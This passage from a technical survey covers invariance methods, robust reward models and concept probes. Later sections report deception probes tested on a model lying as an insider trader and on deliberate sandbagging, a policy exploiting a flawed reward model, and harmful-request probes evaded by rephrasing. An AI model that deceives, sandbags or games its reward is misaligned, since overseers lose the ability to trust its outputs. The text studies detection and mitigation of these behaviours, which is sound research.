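Tramèr and colleagues mainly study what happens when a model learns to ignore changes that matter. Image classifiers often change their answer after tiny alterations that people wouldn't notice. The usual defence is to train a network to keep its answer under every change up to some size $\varepsilon$. For an image of a digit, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, a network trained successfully in this way will still label the changed image as the original digit. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the network may still misclassify images after harmless changes larger than $\varepsilon$, such as moving the whole digit sideways. No choice of $\varepsilon$ rules out both errors when the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people will see a different digit.

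One network was proven to have at least 87% accuracy even when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 pictures of digits within that limit to make them look like other digits. For 88% of the edited pictures, at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label. The network agreed with the raters on only 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels.

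Networks without a guarantee had the same problem. On automatically altered pictures that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Training against larger changes lowered agreement further. Ordinary test accuracy did not show this, because MNIST contains hardly any pictures that lie so close to another digit. Adding small rotations and shifts known to be harmless to the training improved agreement, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

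In text, the size of an edit is an equally poor guide to whether the substance has changed. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats. Replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" makes it a different request. A model trained to ignore one-word changes would treat the two requests alike.

### Partial invariance

Invariance can also remove too much when a feature always matters but its meaning varies. "Sick" is praise in some communities and a complaint in others. IRM would discard the word, because its relation to the verdict differs between environments. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, describe such cases with a variation on the example of the exam marks:

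$$y=x_1+c_e\,x_2+\text{noise},\qquad x_3=y+N(0,1),$$

where $c_e$ is $+1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise each have variance $\sigma^2$. IRM uses only $x_1$, which leaves an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. If someone knows which environments share the same $c_e$ and applies IRM to each group separately, $x_2$ is stable within the group and the error falls to $\sigma^2$. The method still excludes $x_3$, which is an effect of the label.

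Choraria and colleagues propose two versions. Partitioning trains only on the group of environments most similar to the one of interest. Conditioning trains on all the data but applies the invariance penalty only within that group. They tested both by using data on older houses to predict the prices of houses built from 1970 to 2010.

| Method | Houses used | Average squared error | Squared error, worst decade |
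|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance, partitioning | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| Partial invariance, conditioning | 1910–1970, penalty on 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Partitioning had a barely lower average error than ERM trained on the same houses (0.427 against 0.431), so most of its advantage over ERM trained on all the houses comes from leaving out the oldest ones. The penalty made more difference in the worst decade. When the task was labelling technical terms in computer science papers, the best version reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for IRM and 80.0% for ERM. The gain over ERM is about as large as the variation between training runs.

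Under the same idea, a reward model would have to be invariant to length on questions that a few words answer completely, such as the capital of France, but not on requests for instructions. Someone would first have to sort the questions into these two groups. Choraria and colleagues warn that without outside information, the work of finding the right grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments.

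### Paired tests

A model can pass any invariance test by ignoring its input, so a proper evaluation also needs pairs of inputs that should get different predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language models, defines a test for each case. An invariance test changes the input in a way that preserves the label, so the prediction should stay the same. A directional expectation test changes the input so that the prediction should move in a known direction. Neither test needs a correct label for the original text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the second kind a sensitivity test and describes the ideal edit as the smallest one that would reverse the true label.

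Let $s(x)$ be the score of a text, $x'$ a rewrite with the same substance and $x^\dagger$ a small edit that makes the text worse. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives formulas for image captions that also suit other scores:

$$E_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|s(x)-s(x')\big|,\qquad E_{\text{sens}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big[s(x)-s(x^{\dagger})\big].$$

The first should be close to zero and the second clearly positive.

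Suppose a developer has 100 correct answers about cooking and a scorer that gives each text a number from 0 to 1. The developer pairs each answer with a rewrite and with a harmful edit, which gives 100 pairs of each kind. For the answer "Boil the egg for six minutes for a soft yolk," the rewrite is "For a soft yolk, give the egg six minutes in boiling water," and the harmful edit changes "six" to "sixteen". The scorer passes on a rewrite if the score moves by no more than 0.1 from the original answer's score, and on a harmful edit if the score falls by more than 0.1.

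| Scorer | Rewrites passed | Harmful edits passed | Answers with both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every text | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Random score for every text | about 19 | about 40 | about 8 |
| A fairly good scorer | 90 | 60 | 50 to 60 |
| Ideal scorer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaging the first two columns would give the constant scorer 50%, making it look mediocre instead of useless. The last column avoids this. It is based on contrast consistency, a metric from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that gives credit only when a model is right about every text in a group of close variants.

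*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) applied a similar design to a reward signal, using 100 correct answers from each of four areas, including arithmetic and programming. A fixed rule made each answer wrong, for instance by replacing the final number or changing "==" to "!=" in a program, and a verifier confirmed the error. Another version added a harmless prefix, and a third had both the error and the prefix. The correct version received the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of the comparisons, and the errors lowered the reward more than the prefix did. Because no language model made the edits, the design avoids many of the problems with rewriting, but it works only where software can check the answer. Changing only the final number also makes it contradict any working above it, so a scorer could detect the mismatch without determining which number is right.

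*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing only for invariance can be misleading, because a model that ignores changes in presentation may also ignore changes in substance. The paper tests two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Rewording or padding a solution changed the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so both models looked highly invariant. The researchers then paired solutions with the wrong questions. Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's reward fell by a full point for some solutions but barely changed for many others.

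Qwen may have done poorly on the swapped questions because they tested something it wasn't trained to judge. Its developers trained it to find the first wrong step in a solution, and a correct solution to a different problem may not contain one.

A model can also fail a sensitivity test for more than one reason. Joshi and colleagues tested the same model on two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the paired sentences share most of their words, but the first does not imply the second. The model was right on 93.6% of one set and 56.2% of the other. The harder set used constructions, such as the passive voice, that were rare in the training data, so the model's errors on it do not show how much it relied on shared words. A sensitivity test should therefore include several kinds of harmful edits. People also need to check a sample of the supposedly harmless rewrites, because if one changes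 the meaning, the test will penalize a scorer for responding to the change.

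## Reward models meant to ignore length, style and flattery

A reward model that overrates long or flattering answers passes the error on to every language model trained on its scores. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with methods borrowed from domain generalization, such as distribution matching, adversarial training and altered copies of training examples. Most report clearer gains than IRM had on images, but few of their comparisons are as strict as DomainBed's. A reward model also faces a harder test than an image classifier, because training a language model on its scores in effect searches for its mistakes.

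### How large the biases are

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, measures the effect of style directly. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, each written in several styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. Ye and colleagues list results for twelve existing reward models, which scored between 80.2% and 90.7% on the easy comparisons and between 34.5% and 53.0% on the hard ones. Nine of the twelve scored below 50% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than random guessing.

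Format can also inflate a score. RewardBench is a widely used test in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. *reWordBench* points out that in its mathematics questions, the result is always in a LaTeX box in the right answer and under a heading in the wrong one. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from more than 95% to as low as 73%. The researchers tested 28 such changes to the benchmark's texts, and 18 of them knocked the top reward model on the original texts out of first place.

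Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. At test time they added it to 30% of both. A standard reward model trained on the altered data was right on 59.2% of these test pairs, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the unaltered data. The phrase is more an eager opening than real flattery, so the experiment shows how readily a reward model picks up a cue, but not how much sycophancy it rewards in practice.

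Yang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored longer correct solutions to mathematics problems lower than shorter ones, the reverse of the expected bias. A fixed deduction for length might help in conversation, but it would make this bias worse. All these measurements are of reward models built on language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Penalties on attributes named in advance

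The most direct remedy is to name an attribute and penalize any dependence of the score on it. Wang and colleagues sort the answers into $M$ bins, for example by length, and add the maximum mean discrepancy between the scores in each pair of bins to the usual loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The penalty pushes the score to be independent of length across all answers, while the conditional version does this separately for chosen and rejected answers. Both need only a value of the attribute for each answer, so length is easy to handle. For discrimination, the researchers had to search the data for demographic terms and sort them into 60 groups.

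Ye and colleagues penalize several attributes at once. Simple rules measure an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. If $\Phi_j$ is the value of attribute $j$ and $\Delta r$ the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\frac1N\sum\log\sigma\big(\Delta r-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\text{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

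$$K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big),$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity fades. $K$ is 1 if the two answers have identical attributes and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The first term therefore demands a slightly larger gap in score when no listed shortcut could explain the choice. The second discourages any correlation between the score and each attribute.

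Both effects are small. Neither $\lambda_1$ nor $\lambda_2$ exceeds 0.1 during training. At that value, the first term increases a pair's influence on training by at most about 10%. In the earlier example where length agrees with quality 80% of the time, a perfect scorer's correlation with length is 0.6, so the second term would add 0.036 to its loss. By comparison, a model that has learned nothing has a preference loss of 0.69. The small effects are probably fortunate, because the list of supposed shortcuts includes helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

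On RM-Bench, the resulting model has the highest average of those listed, about 71% compared with 70.1% for the next best. The other models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. The model's results are less favourable when broken down by difficulty.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
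| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| Ye and colleagues (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |

The new model leads on the easy and normal comparisons combined, but five of the twelve other models beat it on the hard ones, and style still changes its accuracy by nearly 44 points. Yet Ye and colleagues report that its scores on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Both findings can be true because formatting was not among the attributes tested for correlation. Also, if difficult questions attract long answers and low scores, length and score can be uncorrelated across the whole benchmark even though the longer of two answers to the same question usually scores higher. The model's scores therefore came close to passing an independence test without being invariant to style.

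### Pairs that teach what matters

Instead of naming shortcuts, one can name the substance. Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and have it rewrite an answer to be better or worse in just one of them. Each rewrite forms an ordinary preference pair with its original. The neutral pairs, two answers placed under an unrelated question, count as ties. The combined loss is

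$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta r)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r)+\log\sigma(-\Delta r)\big].$$

The printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, apparently by mistake. The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score, and it is 1.13 when their scores are two points apart. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and kept only the new pairs on which a plain reward model was wrong or had low confidence.

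A rewrite that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer, which could teach the reward model to score longer answers higher. The neutral pairs include the same rewrites to counteract this. The method can therefore address shortcuts nobody has listed, but only if they vary between the paired answers.

*reWordBench* uses paraphrases. Its reward model predicts a human rating $s$, and an extra term penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

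$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 in most experiments. They also ran a control that adds the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same rating, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of extra data. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench texts, then on the transformed ones.

| Category | Standard (%) | Paraphrases as extra data (%) | Penalty on score differences (%) |
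|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The paper highlights that the penalty roughly halves the drop on Chat Hard, a set of conversations whose answers differ subtly. But more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original texts. Accuracy on the transformed texts, the fairer measure, rose by about three to four points in three categories and fell by two in Safety, which the training data did not specifically cover.

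The model trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to typing errors, added punctuation and other unrelated changes. This is the best evidence in these papers that training on one kind of change can reduce sensitivity to others. Oddly, its robustness to paraphrases improved unevenly. The drop that paraphrases caused shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 points in Safety, hardly changed in Chat Hard and grew slightly in Reasoning.

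### Changing the internal representation

The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, needs neither a list of shortcuts nor rewritten answers. It takes the language model's internal summary $h$ of a question and answer and splits it into two parts. A "causal" part $z^c$ of 128 numbers feeds the reward, and a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ of 512 numbers does not. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\text{KL}(z^c)+\lambda_2\,\text{KL}(z^{nc})+\lambda_3\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2-\lambda_4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

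The first term is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry. The fourth term requires that a decoder be able to reconstruct $h$ from the two parts together, as $\hat h$. The last term trains a second predictor to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$ alone, while training the rest of the network to make that predictor fail.

This loss has no obvious way of removing shortcuts. If length predicts the choices in the training data, the last term pushes information about length out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in $z^c$, where the reward can use it. The limit on $z^c$ discourages cues that add little, so a strong shortcut can remain. Yang and colleagues prove that the method's ideal form recovers the causal part, but the proof assumes several environments between which the spurious features vary, and a representation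 with the same distribution in all of them. The loss uses one pooled data set and no environments. Lin and colleagues' example, in which two different histories produce the same pool, shows that such data cannot reveal which of two predictive features is stable.

The measured effects are still large. When Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length, the standard deviation of average reward across groups was 0.03 with the adversarial term and 0.13 without it. With the planted phrase, their model's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 59.2% for the standard model. Two methods that had the feature to ignore specified were less accurate than theirs. The MMD penalty reached 67.1%, and ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score, reached 66.7%.

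Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, treat the problem as domain adaptation. Their method, DIAL, has preference data from a source domain, such as English, and answers without any preferences from a target domain, such as Korean. A critic $d$ learns to give source answers higher values than target answers, and the language model learns representations on which the critic fails:

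$$\min_{\theta}\max_{d}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}^{\text{source}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d].$$

A further penalty keeps the critic's output from changing too steeply. The difference between the two averages then approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 66.1% on Reddit answers translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A reward model trained on preferences in the target language reached 65.9%, so unlabelled text worked about as well as labels. The result was much weaker when the source was short fragments of student essays and the target was whole essays. The correlation with human marks rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, while two simpler methods reached 0.57 and training on marked essays gave 0.86. Translation changes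 an answer's presentation but little of its substance, whereas a whole essay has qualities, such as structure, that a fragment cannot show.

Wu and Choudhury also describe how the alignment can go wrong. Suppose the source task is to spot the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to spot the fruit among vegetables. The model can make the two sets of representations look alike and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which works on the source task but fails on the target task.

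### Were the simpler alternatives given a fair chance?

The next table compares each method's accuracy with the accuracy of a plain reward model and of the best other method in the same test. GRM, RRM and GoalRM are earlier attempts at more robust reward models. The table omits Wang and colleagues because their main results concern trained language models.

| Method | Base model | Test | Plain (%) | Best alternative (%) | Method (%) |
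|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | RewardBench | 84.7 | 87.0 (GRM) | 87.8 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B | RewardBench | 79.1 | 83.5 (RRM) | 85.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | four unfamiliar dialogue sets | 59.7 | 60.7 (GoalRM) | 62.3 |
| Wu and Choudhury | Gemma 2B | translated Reddit answers | 62.0 | 61.7 (extra training on target text) | 66.1 |
| *reWordBench* | Llama-3 | transformed Chat Hard | 54.1 | 54.6 (paraphrases as data) | 57.7 |

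Every method beats the plain model, which IRM did not do on most image data. In three of the five rows, the lead over the best alternative is two points or less. None of these papers includes RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, in its main comparisons.

RRM, which adds training pairs built from answers to other questions, accounts for about two thirds of the gain that Srivastava and colleagues report in this setting. Their model's lead over RRM grew to 5.3 points when the reward model compared two answers directly instead of scoring each, but fell to 2.6 when the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the new pairs in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of the benefit may therefore come from information about good answers that the rewriting model adds to the pairs, rather than from ignoring style. The biggest gains were in Safety, while on Chat Hard their model scored 3.3 points below RRM in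 the setting shown in the table.

Tuning is a weak point, as it was in the early work on images. Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods at their official settings. InfoRM, a similar method without the split into two parts, therefore had a weight of 0.1 on its information limit. CausalRM used 0.001 for the corresponding term, and its accuracy fell at 0.01 in the researchers' own trials. The two weights may not be exactly comparable, but InfoRM could well have done better with a smaller one. The researchers' trials measured accuracy on the same seven mathematics benchmarks as the final results, and the chosen settings lie near the peak. If the researchers used those scores to choose the settings, this was oracle selection. Ye and colleagues say they did not specifically tune their two weights, which avoids that problem but leaves it unclear how much their results depend on those weights.

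Wang and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty and varied the settings of both. The main comparisons in all six papers leave out ensembles, which average several reward models so that their separate mistakes partly cancel. They also leave out a plain reward model trained on data in which long and short answers win equally often, although balancing the groups worked better than most invariance methods on images.

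Using a larger model is another alternative. Srivastava and colleagues found that a plain reward model with 9 billion parameters scored 79.1% on RewardBench, compared with 72.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model trained with their method. But size did not make reward models robust in *reWordBench*, which tested ten leading ones with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found similar drops in small and large models.

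### What happens when a language model trains on the score

Benchmarks test a reward model on answers that somebody else chose, so they can miss a rare fault that matters greatly in training. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates. Only about 2% of random pairs of answers contain it, so it barely lowers benchmark accuracy. But if a developer samples 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-$n$, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 contains the phrase.

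Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes how often the phrase occurs. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from and $\beta$ the price of moving away from it. The best solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the phrase adds $b$ points whatever else the answer contains, training multiplies the odds of using it by $e^{b/\beta}$. The table shows how often a phrase that starts out in 1% of answers appears at the optimum.

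| Bonus for the phrase | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.7% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 points | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

Removing nine tenths of a bias lets a developer optimize ten times as hard before the phrase dominates the outputs, but the phrase will still dominate if optimization continues. Training usually stops before the optimum, so reducing the bias can be enough in practice. The same calculation applies separately to every bias, including those nobody has identified.

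Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that benchmark accuracy can mislead. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model on mathematics problems with each of four reward models. The first column gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs from five unfamiliar benchmarks. The second shows how often its score fell when the researchers replaced the correct final answer in a solution with a wrong one. The third gives the language model's accuracy on the five benchmarks after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy beforehand was 80.0%.

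| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Score fell when the answer became wrong (%) | Language model's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0 | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 70.1 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 29.1 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 86.1 | 89.6 |

GoalRM and InfoRM are almost equally accurate on pairs, but the language models trained on them ended up nearly 39 points apart. The model trained on InfoRM increasingly wrote incomplete solutions with no final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward diverged from its real accuracy. The sensitivity test ranks the four reward models in the same order as the final results. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the test also covered two benchmarks not in the other columns. Still, it would have indicated InfoRM's failure in advance, which accuracy on pairs did not. CausalRM's lead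 over GoalRM shrinks from 3.4 points on pairs to 1.1 after training.

Wang and colleagues also used PPO. They planted "Yes, you are right." in 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, and measured how often the trained language model used the phrase. The rate was 92.7% with a standard reward model, 62.6% with the penalty for overall dependence and 19.8% with the conditional version. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a question counts when any or all of 50 sampled answers contain the phrase.) Veitch and colleagues' theory would predict this order. Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase according to which answer was better, so the label caused the presentation. In such data, the score should be independent of the phrase only among answers of the same quality.

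The paper's other experiments gave less consistent results. The researchers altered three collections of reviews so that every positive review mentioned one topic, then trained language models to classify the sentiment. For film reviews that mentioned music, accuracy was 74.0% with the standard reward model, 88.4% with the overall penalty and only 55.7% with the conditional penalty. For shoe reviews that mentioned size, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 54.1% to 85.9%, while the overall penalty left it about the same. A developer choosing between the two penalties in advance could easily have picked the worse one. Wang and colleagues also report that their method achieved a better trade-off between length and win rate than a standard reward model with a length penalty.

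Best-of-$n$ sampling applies more optimization as $n$ grows. Srivastava and colleagues picked the best of 4 to 32 answers with their reward model and with a plain one, and had GPT-4 compare the two choices. Their model won 28.1% of the comparisons and lost 13.9% with 4 answers, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% with 32. They take the widening gap as a sign of robustness to rare shortcuts, which are more likely to turn up in a larger sample. But ties also became less common. Excluding ties, their model won 67% of the comparisons in both cases, so its advantage did not really grow with the amount of search.

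*reWordBench* reports that when its paraphrase-trained reward model and a standard one each picked the best of 64 answers, the paraphrase-trained model's picks won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the language model that had written the training paraphrases, so it may share some preferences with the reward model trained on them. Controlling for length did not change the overall result. Ye and colleagues report higher win rates at moderate length, both for the best of 8 answers and for models trained on preferences that their reward model had labelled. The mathematics results are firmer evidence, because the judges in these comparisons are language models that tend to rate certain styles higher.

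Wu and Choudhury update the reward model as the language model's answers change during training. After each round of PPO, they collect answers from the current language model and adapt the reward model to them, treating them as the unlabelled target domain. In a test on XSTest questions, the language model learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions.

This method accounts for the shift in a way that a fixed penalty cannot, but it shares the weakness of all methods that match overall distributions. Exactly half the answers in the original preference pairs are chosen ones. If training works, most of the language model's later answers should be good, so making them indistinguishable from the original mixture would mean treating some good answers like rejected ones. One small set of questions with a clear right decision is not enough to tell how often that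 happens.

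## Probes meant to read a concept and not its wording

A probe is simpler than a reward model because it has only one layer to fit and the language model it reads is not trained on the probe's score. The results on frozen image features therefore apply almost directly. In those experiments, ordinary training often produced features good enough for a robust predictor, and the hard part was finding the right weights for the final layer. For deception probes, it is also hard to obtain examples that certainly show deception.

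### A final layer on a language model

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the standard linear probe as logistic regression on averaged activations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $h_{i,j}$ is the activation vector at one layer for token $j$ of text $i$, and the text has $n_i$ tokens, the probe computes

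$$\hat p_i=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\bar h_i+b\big),\qquad \bar h_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}h_{i,j}.$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the recorded labels. This is ERM for a single layer, and it is the same fit that deep feature reweighting performs on an image network, apart from the averaging.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran what amounts to the frozen-feature experiment for deception. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, then tested it in three other settings. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must report it or answer a question about it. In the third, the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks (sandbagging). They scored the probe by AUROC, the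 probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Test setting | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Trader's answer to a direct question | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column used only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most, known as principal components. Those directions therefore contained the information needed for the new settings, but training on role-play did not find the right weights.

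### More activations than examples

Yoo and Skapars kept 231 of the 371 role-play answers after removing the ambiguous ones. Each activation vector has 4,096 entries. When there are fewer examples than entries and no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, the equations $w^{\top}\bar h_i=y_i$ have a solution for any set of labels, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe has found anything. An IRMv1 penalty computed on the same examples doesn't help either, because it can vanish when a model fits every example, as it can with large networks.

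In practice researchers usually add a regularization term, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which keeps the weights small. For the probe that minimizes the training error $R(w)$ plus this term, the gradient of $R$ equals $-\lambda w$, so

$$w^{\top}\nabla R(w)=-\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the derivative that IRMv1 squares, computed here on the pooled data. Regularization therefore keeps the penalty from falling to zero, but the penalty then partly measures how much regularization has shrunk the weights rather than how much the environments differ. The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues computes the penalty on held-out examples, which avoids the false zero caused by exact fitting.

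Regularization also makes the probe favour prominent features. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units along a direction for wording and by 2 units along a direction for harm, and that wording and harm always agree in training. The examples then lie at $(5,1)$ and $(-5,-1)$, and the weights are proportional to $(5,1)$ for every value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore makes the probe less confident but does not change its reliance on wording, which contributes 25/26 of the score, or 96%. A harmful request in harmless wording lies at $(-5,1)$ and gets a negative score, so the probe classifies it as harmless.

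Regularization does help with the many directions along which the activations hardly vary, because a probe needs large weights to use them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A regularized probe therefore has less freedom to fit the data than its number of weights suggests. But Yoo and Skapars also regularized their probes and still got 0.606 on sandbagging.

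### Giving the probe fewer inputs

Another way to limit a probe's freedom is to let it use only a few features, preferably ones with a recognizable meaning. Sparse autoencoders provide such features by translating an activation vector into thousands of "latents". Only a few latents are active at a time, and many seem to correspond to a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and compared these probes with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations.

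For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with the sparse probes among the candidates and once without. A sparse probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also didn't improve average performance at any training-set size between 2 and 1,024 examples, or when one class was rare. On eight test sets with altered inputs, such as translations, logistic regression on the raw activations usually generalized better than the sparse probes.

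One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. It depended on the English wording rather than the concept in its description. In another task, distinguishing AI-written text from human text, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw using ordinary logistic regression, by checking which tokens in other text scored highest.

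Yoo and Skapars had more success with principal components. They used labelled test data to pick the few of the 100 components that transferred best, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the trader's report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. This is oracle selection, and they call the result an upper bound. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse in both settings, so having fewer inputs does not explain the gain.

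They then tried to choose components without test data. They gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and it described the contrast and rated how likely the component was to help detect deception in other settings. Nineteen components got the highest rating twice. A probe using those components reached 0.881 on the trader's report, most of the way to the upper bound, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The language model supplies outside knowledge about which features are substantive, much like a person deciding that tint is irrelevant to identifying cows.

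The judge and the search sometimes disagreed. For example, the judge gave a component that contrasts medical leave with project updates 3 out of 10 as a topic cue, but the search had selected it for two of the three settings. Either the component captures something general that the judge missed, or the search selected it because of a coincidence. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes its directions from activations recorded while the model plays harmful and harmless characters, and reports better transfer across datasets than with raw activations.

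### Harmful requests in new phrasing and longer prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes for harmful requests on seven language models. The harmless examples came from one collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two published collections. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful collections. Larger models did not help. When trained on one of the harmful collections, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 7.5% of the requests in one new collection, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.5%.

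A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar collections, so a probe could score well there without representing harm. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". Probes trained on the originals recognized only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. That share rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o rephrased the altered requests.

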